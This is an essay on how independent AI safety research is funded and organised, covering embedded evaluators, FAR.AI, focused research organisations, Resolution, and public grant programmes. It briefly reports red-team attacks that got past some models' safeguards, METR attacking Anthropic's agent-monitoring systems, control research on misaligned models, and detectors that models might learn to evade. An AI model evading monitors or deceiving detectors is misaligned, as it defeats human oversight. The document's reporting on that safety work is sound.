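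Researchers can also depend on a company for free use of its models. The Hugging Face investigators used roughly $400,000 worth in six days, nearly as much as the $476,000 computing contract for the models trained on filtered data. A donor could have paid for that use but could not have bought the transcripts.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with roughly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

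Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for this arrangement. Outsiders have often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which tests of the model alone can't measure. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, but the incident does support the argument.

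By late November, both companies had started to let evaluators in. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (CNA and Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms for three of these evaluators.

| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, for six people; no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |
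| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's study of research speed began before Anthropic made its September commitment, and McCandlish described the two as separate. In October, Anthropic gave METR the broader access shown in the table, and it has said it may expand SecureBio's rights later.

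OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, including METR, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

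Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The company gives each evaluator "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on the task, which is less than an employee's access. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know what the employee had said.

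Employees may also be afraid to talk. While OpenAI was still finalising these contracts, it dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if OpenAI is right, a colleague who believed the two might avoid talking to the next evaluator. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help if staff trusted that the interviews were private.

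Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings barely influence a company's decisions. A company could still ignore the advice of an evaluator with excellent access and full publication rights.

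### Disagreement and variety

A donor might fund researchers outside the labs because they can disagree with a developer without risking their jobs. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

People inside companies disagree with their employers too, and they may know more about the problem. But Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities only when he was leaving. An outside organisation can publish a critical review and continue its work.

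Outsiders may also try methods that a company would not. For example, Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control (limiting the damage from a misaligned model), although Redwood researchers had already published some. By 2026, Anthropic was putting control into practice by letting METR attack its systems for monitoring its own agents. METR also compared Anthropic's progress with other developers'. On Anthropic's own index, capabilities were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR did not know whether Anthropic had understated its models' earlier scores or had tuned them less to the tests than its competitors had.

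These few examples cannot show that outsiders as a group use a wider range of methods. Outsiders may even become more alike if they all want to work at the same few companies.

### Reasons to doubt the outsiders

Outsiders see less than insiders. The Hugging Face investigators had six days, could not search OpenAI's systems and had to leave out the training that produced the behaviour. METR has much better access at Anthropic, but even that excludes the models' architecture. A donor who only wanted to know the truth about a model might do better to fund a good researcher inside the company, but would then have to trust the company to publish the findings.

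Outsiders and lab staff also often know each other. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work on alignment at OpenAI. METR began within the Alignment Research Center, for which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time was married to a co-founder of Anthropic. Some donors' wealth also depends on the value of AI companies. These connections are not evidence that anyone changed a finding because of them, and they may help with access, since a company is probably more willing to open its records to people it knows. But the two sides may share assumptions that neither thinks to question, which is difficult to detect from a published report.

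It is harder to find out whether evaluators soften their findings to keep their access. Both sides know that a developer that disliked a report could choose not to invite the evaluator back. The investigators at OpenAI changed the tone and emphasis of their report after the company commented on it. The changes could be ordinary editing, but readers can't tell without the earlier draft.

METR's November reports are some evidence against the fear. METR announced that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much the company's research was accelerating, even though METR had only recently received its new access and Anthropic was preparing to go public. But investors might welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast, so the announcement may have taken less courage than it seems. The judgement about the early warning threshold is less likely to have pleased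 the company.

Evaluators can make softening easier to detect. When METR (2026) changed its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published both versions, with an appendix explaining the differences. A donor could require this as a condition of a grant, at least when the developer's redactions allow it.

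## How independent organisations are set up to do this work

The fourth premise is that independent research organisations can carry out projects that universities and companies leave undone. One advantage over a university group is that they can employ people who will never need a thesis or a first-author paper. According to *What’s New at FAR.AI*, FAR.AI had the equivalent of eleven and a half full-time staff at the end of 2023: the chief executive, the chief operating officer, five technical staff, three people in operations and one and a half in communications. It also had its own computing cluster, which partner organisations could use. But a nonprofit still has to become large before it can lead large projects. Many professors have at least as many technical staff as FAR.AI did, and FAR.AI wished at the time that it could develop more research agendas.

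Independent organisations can often spend their money more freely. US federal grants tend to stop researchers from buying what they think is most important, such as equipment, according to the Institute for Progress' *Fund organizations, not projects*. A donor can instead give an organisation several years of funding and let its leaders decide how to use it. That makes it easier to keep engineers employed between projects and to pay them more than a university would.

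Salaried staff can also drop a bad idea and move to another project more easily than doctoral students, who may have nothing to put in a thesis if they give up on a topic after two years.

### FAR.AI's portfolio

When FAR.AI started, a few alignment agendas, mainly human feedback and interpretability, had large teams. Many others had only one to three researchers. FAR.AI lent engineers to these researchers and planned to invest more in whatever worked. By December 2023 it did most of its research in-house, but it still wanted a varied portfolio. It said other AI safety labs, by contrast, bet on a single direction.

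Suppose an institute has ten ideas, two of which would succeed at full size. A full project costs $3 million and a pilot study costs $200,000. Running all ten in full would cost $30 million, or $15 million per success. If the institute runs ten pilots first and uses them to select both good ideas and one bad one, it spends $2 million on pilots and $9 million on three full projects, or $5.5 million per success. But if the pilots are no better than chance, the three full projects will produce only 0.6 successes on average, at over $18 million each, so the institute would have done better to skip the pilots.

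A portfolio therefore suits questions that a small experiment can partly answer, such as whether a new attack gets past a model's safeguards. It is less suited to research on systems far more capable than today's. The AI agents that tried to answer open-ended research questions gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, poorly designed tests, and a hurried institute could make the same mistake.

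FAR.AI's work on lie detectors is an example of a project that grew. In 2025 its researchers trained language models using a detector for dishonest answers. This could make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the detector's reliability and the training method. A year later they tried the method on models of different sizes. Larger models showed less undetected deception, provided the detector was trained on the same kind of material as the model.

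FAR.AI received over $30 million in funding commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team, and support at least 20 fellows annually. By 2028, FAR.AI wants to achieve three to five "major technical breakthroughs", influence the safety standards that frontier labs adopt, and inform key decision-makers.

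It will be hard to tell whether FAR.AI has met these aims, because the announcement doesn't define a breakthrough. It compares the potential of FAR.AI's research to that of training from human feedback, but three advances of that importance by 2028 would be extraordinary for a team of thirty, so FAR.AI may have something smaller in mind.

During 2026 FAR.AI has put more emphasis on getting others to use safety methods, and it now describes itself as a research and adoption nonprofit. It tests promising ideas on models close to the frontier, then advises developers and governments on using them. Its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tests models for developers including OpenAI before release and for governments afterwards, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*. The European Commission has chosen FAR.AI to lead a group developing tests of whether AI could help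 someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a leaderboard that compared the safeguards of four frontier models under the same conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while the testers got past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Gleave's reason for the comparison, given in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, was that people put enormous effort into measuring what models can do and almost none into checking whether their safeguards work. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use, so a company would find it hard to call it impractical.

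The case for this work rests more on independence than on size. Any university group can afford $300, although it may not have people as good at breaking safeguards. Readers would have little reason to trust a company's ranking of its own model against its competitors'. Testing is also closer to a commercial service than FAR.AI's earlier research was. If developers and governments would pay for it, donors could spend their money on something else.

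FAR.AI also funds academics and independent researchers. It received a $12 million grant for this, but it considered only people whom experts had nominated because it did not have enough staff to evaluate open applications.

### Focused research organisations

A focused research organisation (FRO) has one job and a limited time to do it. The idea came from researchers in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT who mostly worked on brain mapping, according to MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) proposed that the US government set up 16 FROs over four years. Each would get $25–75 million over five to seven years ($5–15 million a year) and would produce one tool, dataset or process for other scientists to use.

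The argument for focused research organisations (FROs) was that academia rewards individual credit and companies have little reason to produce public goods. An FRO would have a chief executive and full-time staff, like a startup, but would answer to its funders instead of shareholders. It could pay enough to attract very good people.

Two years later, The Entrepreneurs Network's *A New Model for Science* (2022) gave three conditions for an FRO project. It must be too big for a single academic lab, too complex for a loose collaboration between labs, and not profitable enough for a startup or a corporate research department. The argument for independent AI safety research is nearly the same, except that an FRO project must meet all three conditions. The second condition also answers the objection that five universities might manage together what one professor can't.

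A private organisation modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency, could also fill this gap. Its programme managers would work out what was holding up a promising technology and pay outside teams to remove the obstacles. This could suit work that is too uncertain for a startup and needs too much engineering for academia. Rodriques and Marblestone preferred to put everyone in one organisation, because a single programme manager would find it harder to keep separate universities and companies working towards the same goal.

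Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to set up focused research organisations (FROs). In 2025, they looked back on almost a dozen launches in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*. They had chosen projects that 10 to 30 people could finish in three to seven years for $20–50 million. FROs seem able to produce results. One, for example, has described methods that let scientists analyse the proteins in nearly 30 times as many samples at once.

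Marblestone and Gamick found milestones harder to set than they had expected. Many early proposals copied DARPA's contracts, which set numerical goals years in advance, but the teams often couldn't predict the right goals. Marblestone and Gamick now recommend a fixed overall aim, intermediate goals that can change, and short-term tasks that the team revises several times a year. They also recommend go/no-go points, at which a team checks whether the basic idea still makes sense and may close the project early.

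This flexibility also lets a team revise its goals to match whatever it has managed to do. Convergent tries to prevent this by sitting on the boards of its FROs and holding them to the most important milestones.

Rodriques and Marblestone's original proposal for focused research organisations (FROs) allowed renewal only in exceptional cases, so that FROs would not continue by default. Each FRO has to plan from the start who will take over its results, which might be a permanent foundation, a public body or a company. Staff need new jobs when an FRO closes, and Rodriques and Marblestone wanted FROs to help them find work.

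A time limit would have suited the project that trained models on filtered data, but not METR's measurements of how long professionals take to complete tasks. A focused research organisation (FRO) could assemble one excellent set of tasks, but somebody else would have to keep replacing it after the FRO closed.

None of the ten FROs that Convergent Research listed in April 2026 was dedicated to AI safety. The closest may be the Lean FRO, which develops software for checking mathematical proofs. Such proofs can also show that a computer program does what it should, and AI systems are getting better at writing them. Convergent has worked with the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to find candidates for new FROs. They chose five teams from nearly 100 applications for a six-month residency, including one working on governing AI through computer hardware. They plan to launch at least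 one FRO in Britain, though it may not be about AI.

One reason for the absence may be that someone who expects superintelligence within three years won't want to start a seven-year project. Many safety questions also change too fast for a team to specify the finished product in advance, and organisations such as METR and FAR.AI already do some of what a safety FRO would do. More money for FROs may be available soon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* reports that the US National Science Foundation has announced up to $1 billion for a pilot programme of independent research organisations.

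### Resolution's bet on theory

Resolution is a much larger organisation. Its only aim is to find good reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to be confident that the system will do what people intend. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported its launch in June 2026 under its first name, Sequent. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Other founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small organisation that uses pure mathematics to study how neural networks learn.

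AI companies mostly find out whether a safety method works by trying it. Resolution argues that this gives them little idea of when the method will fail, particularly in situations that nobody can test in advance. It hopes to prove a limited guarantee that, with long enough training and enough data, the chance of unsafe behaviour would become tolerably small. Mathematicians have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning systems but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to prove them for neural networks either. It aims to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

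Debate between two copies of an AI system shows why this work needs several kinds of theory. Game theory might show that honesty is the best strategy for both copies, but that won't help if ordinary training never gets them to adopt it, so researchers also need to understand how neural networks learn. Timaeus's mathematics might show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Resolution wants specialists in these subjects to work together every day. If separate organisations exchanged ideas every six months and superintelligence arrived in three years, they would have only six chances to learn from each other.

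Theory is usually cheap, so most of it falls among the small and unprofitable projects. Resolution expects its own theoretical work to be expensive because AI agents will do much of the research, and running them takes a lot of compute. It also needs engineers to build the software around the agents and enough security to persuade companies to share their most advanced models. A large organisation can spread these costs over many projects.

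Combining theory with automation is useful because agents can produce far more ideas than people can check. If agents propose 1,000 results, of which 20 are right, an experiment that passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones leaves 18 right and 98 wrong. A theoretical check that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes would then leave about 16 right and 10 wrong. Together, the two checks raise the share of right results from 2% to 62%.

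However, the two checks may miss the same mistakes. For example, the experiment and the proof might both assume that a model isn't trying to deceive anyone. If half of the 98 wrong results contain an error that the theoretical check can't detect either, about 54 wrong results will pass both checks, and only 23% of the results that pass will be right. Resolution admits that some of the agents' mistakes will be very hard to catch and that automation may not work in time.

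Resolution has also chosen not to do large training runs, though it will pay for small and medium-sized experiments and for the use of AI models as research assistants. This avoids the largest expense in AI research, but it means Resolution must rely on companies to try its ideas at full scale. Resolution says that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build the largest models.

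Resolution's founders considered joining a company, where access to models would have been easier. They decided against it partly because they wanted to be free to speak out loudly if they found that alignment is harder than people hope. They also thought that research inside companies tends to converge on a few urgent experimental projects. Resolution could have the same problem as it grows, so it plans to give each research director a good deal of control over staff and research topics.

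Coefficient Giving is funding Resolution with a grant of up to $160 million, its largest ever for AI safety. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Resolution says the process took six weeks from the first conversation. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, which makes the base grant $1.35 million to $2.7 million per planned employee. Some of the money, however, will go to compute and to researchers elsewhere.

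The conditions on the extra $52 million are quite different from an FRO's go/no-go points. As Resolution describes them, they depend on whether it is growing and could use the money, not on whether its theory is making progress. There may be no better test this early, since useful theory can take years, but the people deciding on the next grant will need a test of the theory's progress.

Other organisations have received large grants too. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a recommendation of $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. That is about $23 million a year, compared with less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years. It also describes a recommendation of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*,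 puts Redwood's grant at $36 million. That is about half Coefficient Giving's figure, so it could be one year's share or a separate grant.

At these rates, each organisation will spend more in a year than the 2020 proposal would have given an FRO. They can easily afford projects such as the models trained on filtered data. If an organisation of this size fails to finish a project, a lack of money will no longer be enough to explain it.

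### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, so Resolution could close if Coefficient Giving changes its mind. FAR.AI is safer because it has several funders, and it expects this to help when conditions change. Coefficient Giving also pays for much of the work at Redwood and Epoch. If Coefficient Giving's staff are wrong about which research is promising, several organisations could make the same mistake.

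Its decisions have become much faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, though this also means fewer people have a chance to notice a bad idea. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approval came 12 days after the first conversation. This speed is an advantage over academic funding, because a question about a new AI model may be out of date before a university grant arrives.

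Having several donors offers less protection if their wealth all comes from the same industry. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that major donors to the field have a lot of money in AI. He asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. In the comments he collected, one person cites an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance but would have guessed higher. Another suggests that safety funding might matter less after such a fall, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

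Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, owned a stake in Anthropic that was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year so that any large profit would go to philanthropy and nobody would suspect a conflict of interest. This removes most of their personal financial incentive to favour Anthropic, but their philanthropy will still have more to give if the company does well.

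### Competition for staff

Resolution pays well above academic and nonprofit norms, but it won't match the shares that frontier labs give their staff. Lab employees who expect their shares to multiply in value may have to give up millions of dollars to leave. Marblestone and Gamick have found that FROs can recruit excellent scientists, including former heads of university departments, who like the mission. FROs still struggle to compete with large technology companies for some of the best-paid positions.

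Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to raise salaries. Higher pay may attract people from companies, but it may also move them between nonprofits. Resolution's founding team came from a government institute and a small research organisation, where they were already working on alignment. They may achieve more together, but the field gained fewer than seven researchers when Resolution was founded.

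Resolution acknowledges that there are too few experienced researchers to lead new organisations and that it may make the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of supervision, so it will do little to train replacements, which university groups do routinely. Resolution hopes to help by giving some of its money to other researchers and working with organisations that train newcomers. FAR.AI's fellowships serve the same purpose. If all large nonprofits hired only experienced people, they would depend on universities and companies to train them.

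Good researchers may also be bad managers. Marblestone and Gamick report that some FRO founders found it hard to make important decisions quickly, release work that wasn't perfect or manage a growing staff. Graduate school rarely teaches these skills. Convergent now advises FROs to hire people with industry experience early and to get coaching for their leaders. An AI safety organisation that doubles or triples in size within a year or two will probably have the same problems.

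### Weak review and funders' preferences

Rodriques and Marblestone wanted a programme manager, rather than a committee of peer reviewers, to choose FROs so that unusual ideas would have a chance. This means that specialists who disagree with an idea may not get to criticise it before the money is spent. Independent organisations can still send their finished work to academic conferences, where reviewers judge it much as they would a professor's. FAR.AI published its first 13 papers at leading conferences. But an organisation can put a leaderboard straight onto its website, and Resolution plans to publish quickly, so outside criticism may come only after people have started using the results.

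The best-informed critics may be people at similar organisations, who often know each other. Gleave, for example, runs FAR.AI and sits on METR's board. This probably helps the two organisations cooperate, but a donor who wanted an independent opinion of either would do better to ask someone other than him.

Sampura Research is a good case for judging how much a funder can influence a project. Its co-founder Rishub Jain used to work on safety at Google DeepMind, where he and his colleagues published a paper in 2024 on combining human and AI checks of AI systems. The combination was only modestly better than AI alone, and some of the team lost interest. Jain left the team and continued the work in his own time, paying for some of the compute himself. He later asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant for research expenses, which encouraged him to propose something more ambitious. According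 to NDTV Profit, he and his co-founder have now raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged.

Supporters of independent research could see this as a success, because a nonprofit can now properly test an idea that a company team dropped after one modest result. A sceptic might reply that the team was right to drop it and that the funder has turned a cheap test into an expensive one. Sampura plans to compare its human-AI combination with AI alone and with human reviewers, and its founders accept that AI alone may perform best. These comparisons could settle much of the disagreement if the tests are good. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts that general benchmarks can show whether AI is safe in the many different ways people use it.

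Coefficient Giving's preference for bigger plans could also affect other applicants. It says that it doesn't want every organisation to grow and will keep rejecting many good proposals. But a researcher who has read about the grants to Resolution and Redwood may reasonably conclude that a $5 million proposal sounds more serious than a $500,000 one. Some safety research needs only a few people, and turning it into a large project wouldn't make it better.

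### Projects that ended or changed form

OpenAI is the most important example of a nonprofit that outgrew its donors. In 2017 Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave it $30 million, about as much as FAR.AI raised from all its funders in 2025. Two years later OpenAI set up a for-profit company because it wanted far more money for compute than donations could provide. It then had to consider investors and products when choosing its research. An organisation like Resolution, which doesn't train large models, has less reason to set up a for-profit company, although it may want to raise more than $1 billion if its methods work.

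Other changes have been less dramatic. The Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between leading AI scientists from China and the West, started as a project inside FAR.AI and became a separate nonprofit in 2025. Researchers from Timaeus joined Resolution because they thought they could not solve the problem with their mathematics unless they combined it with other kinds of theory, and that a small organisation could not afford the engineering for automated research.

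Redwood set out to grow fairly quickly, but by 2023 it had decided to scale back down. It later did some of the first research on controlling misaligned AI, and in 2026 its chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. By then its staff had taught courses to many newcomers, some of whom could apply the training elsewhere. The new grant of more than $70 million will require Redwood to grow fast again, and the earlier cut is a reason for caution about it. But the cut also shows that a nonprofit can shrink and still do useful work.

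## Other ways to get the work done

Governments and companies have tried to get large or unprofitable research done without relying on independent nonprofits. They have given academics free computing, funded projects through grants, invested in companies that sell safety products and services, and pooled money from several AI developers. These approaches address different obstacles, so a group that lacks engineers, for example, gains little from free GPUs.

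### Free computing for universities

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has been testing a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since January 2024. Fourteen other federal agencies and 28 private partners joined the pilot, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), and they contribute computing, data and AI models that researchers can use for free. Applying takes much less work than writing an ordinary grant proposal, since the pilot requires fewer than three pages. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and a committee matches the successful ones to what the partners can offer. Requests had no fixed upper limit in 2024, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

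One project it supported, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), resembles the ten-model study that four GPUs could not finish in a reasonable time. *Hubble* used about 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s to study what language models memorise. Its ten researchers, from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, trained some models on ordinary web text and others on the same text with extra passages from books, biographies and test questions. They randomly chose how often each passage would appear, from 0 to 256 times, so they could measure how much repetition it takes for a model to memorise a passage.

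A password that appeared once in a small training set was easier to extract than one that appeared once in a large training set. Models could also forget sensitive text if they saw it only early in training. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by using more data and putting the sensitive text first. Other researchers can use the models to test methods for removing knowledge, because they know exactly what text the models were trained on.

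The project produced more than ten models, but most were small. Only two combined 8 billion parameters with 500 billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the main experiments took about 7 × 10²² operations, a third of what the ten-model study would need. Still, a university led the work, and public computing made it possible. The project also needed people who could write software for editing the training data. The team later released that software as a separate tool.

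A recent safety project gives a better idea of the full cost. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse after reading about AI systems that behave badly. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, then gave the models thousands of situations with one aligned and one misaligned option. On one set of questions, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. This fell to 9% when about 1% of the training data consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well in similar situations.

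Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100s, so ten runs would take 200,000. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $400,000. The table compares these figures with some of the computing and money on offer.

| Offer | Size | Compared with ten training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR | 1 million H100 GPU-hours | Enough for five such studies |
| NAIRR's operations centre | $35 million over five years | Equal to the cost of 87 studies, but cannot pay for any |
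| Thinking Machines' largest grant | $50,000 in credits | An eighth of the cost of one study, and only for adapting existing models |

Voltage Park, a cloud-computing company, describes its gift to NAIRR in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. The gift would be large for a few safety researchers, but NAIRR also serves medicine, climate science and many other fields. Shared equally among the roughly 900 research teams and educators who used NAIRR in its first two and a half years, it would give each about 1,100 hours, or 6% of one training run.

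In September 2026, NSF awarded the $35 million to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), the centre will build a single website for finding resources, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that provide the computing. NSF does not allow it to buy or run the main hardware, carry out research projects or hold competitions to fund new resources. Agencies and donors therefore still have to provide the computing. When NSF invited bids for the centre in 2025, Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale NAIRR, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million*.

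Free computing also tends to go to people who already know how to use it. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023, and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. NAIRR may do better, and the new centre's training could help, but neither will provide a professor with an engineer for two years.

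### Credits and cheaper experiments

Companies and foundations also offer small amounts of computing. Thinking Machines, for example, offered credits for Tinker, its service for further training of open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, August 2026). The suggested projects are much smaller than training ten models from scratch. A researcher could train a model to find and repair security flaws, then measure whether it had also become better at exploiting them. Another project might test how much time and data an attacker would need to remove a model's safeguards.

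The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, along with computing and office space in San Francisco or Berlin. The institute prefers projects in which AI does much of the work, which it says should replace large staff budgets. This could suit a researcher whose experiments are cheap and easy to score more than someone who needs five engineers to keep a service running.

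Better experimental design can also reduce the funding a project needs. Tice and colleagues found that they could get most of the benefit by adding the invented documents only in the last 10% of training, so ten variants could share the first 90% of one run. Ignoring differences between the stages, this would take the equivalent of 1.9 full runs (about 38,000 GPU-hours) instead of ten. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost would fall from $400,000 to $76,000. Tice and colleagues also saved computing by building their ordinary model from one that O'Brien and colleagues had already released.

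This shortcut won't work for every question. For example, a group studying how a model behaves when it has never read about dangerous biology can't start from a model that has. But the shortcut means a project's size depends partly on what other researchers have published and how cleverly a group designs its experiments.

### The Alignment Project

Grants can pay for staff as well as computing. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million, and new partners brought the total to £27 million. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists backers including public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, four large companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services), and philanthropic organisations such as Schmidt Sciences.

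The first funding round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute first considered whether each idea was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could carry it out. It then helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 received money.

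About one application in 13 succeeded, compared with nearly one in five at the National Science Foundation in 2025. This shows strong demand, although some of the rejected proposals were presumably weak. The two-stage process limits how much of researchers' time is wasted, because most people who had to write a full application were successful.

The projects vary a good deal. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, at Stanford, will test a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. A team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will study, among other things, what AI systems should remember and forget. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two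 communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning.

Government programmes and independent nonprofits can be combined, as when the Alignment Project gave LawZero a grant. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's expert advisory board, so he has a potential conflict of interest even if he had no part in the decision about LawZero.

Most of the grants are too small to create a new institution. A grant of £1 million, the upper end of the usual range, could pay for ten training runs and a few staff, but not for 30 people for several years. The Alignment Project therefore helps mainly with small unprofitable projects and the cheaper large ones. It is too early to judge the research because the institute announced these first grants only in 2026.

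OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. It says it wants to support conceptual and theoretical ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". It also says the field needs work that would still matter if today's leading methods stopped working on more advanced AI. A company that depends on those methods has less reason to look for alternatives, so OpenAI is directly acknowledging that some useful research does not suit companies.

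But OpenAI also argues that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. On that view, outsiders should mostly do inexpensive work and leave the large projects to the labs. Those projects would go undone if the labs then decided they were not worth the GPUs, which is roughly what happened to OpenAI's superalignment team.

### The nonprofit that ARIA never funded

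The British government also planned to fund one much larger team, as part of the £59 million programme on proofs of safety at its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered a single grant of £18 million to an organisation that would do the machine-learning part of the research over two years. The organisation would have had £9 million a year, about the budget that Rodriques and Marblestone proposed for a focused research organisation.

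ARIA would not give the grant to a for-profit company or directly to a university, because it did not expect either to meet its standards of governance and security. A company or university could apply only by setting up a British nonprofit with its own board. The new organisation also had to raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere. ARIA reached the same conclusion as supporters of independent nonprofits, but for different reasons. It was worried about who would control a powerful technology and whether someone might steal it.

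ARIA paid a few teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, and anyone else could apply by 1 October. It then stopped the competition without choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, wrote that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He now expected many of the capabilities that the new organisation would have developed to "come online soon by default". He had already concluded that ARIA would probably select nobody, and he agreed when a colleague suggested stopping at once.

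ARIA moved the £18 million to another part of the programme, which develops open-source software that AI agents can use to build mathematical models and prove things about them. Better frontier models had made the planned nonprofit's work less necessary, but Dalrymple expected them to make this software more useful. If the next generation of commercial models would make a project redundant, a donor may do better to fund work that those models would make more valuable.

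The programme's aims also changed. It had originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", which would check that its actions met mathematical safety requirements. By May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, had judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this was less likely. She turned the programme's attention to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications such as energy networks, though existing projects could finish, according to its *Safeguarded AI*.

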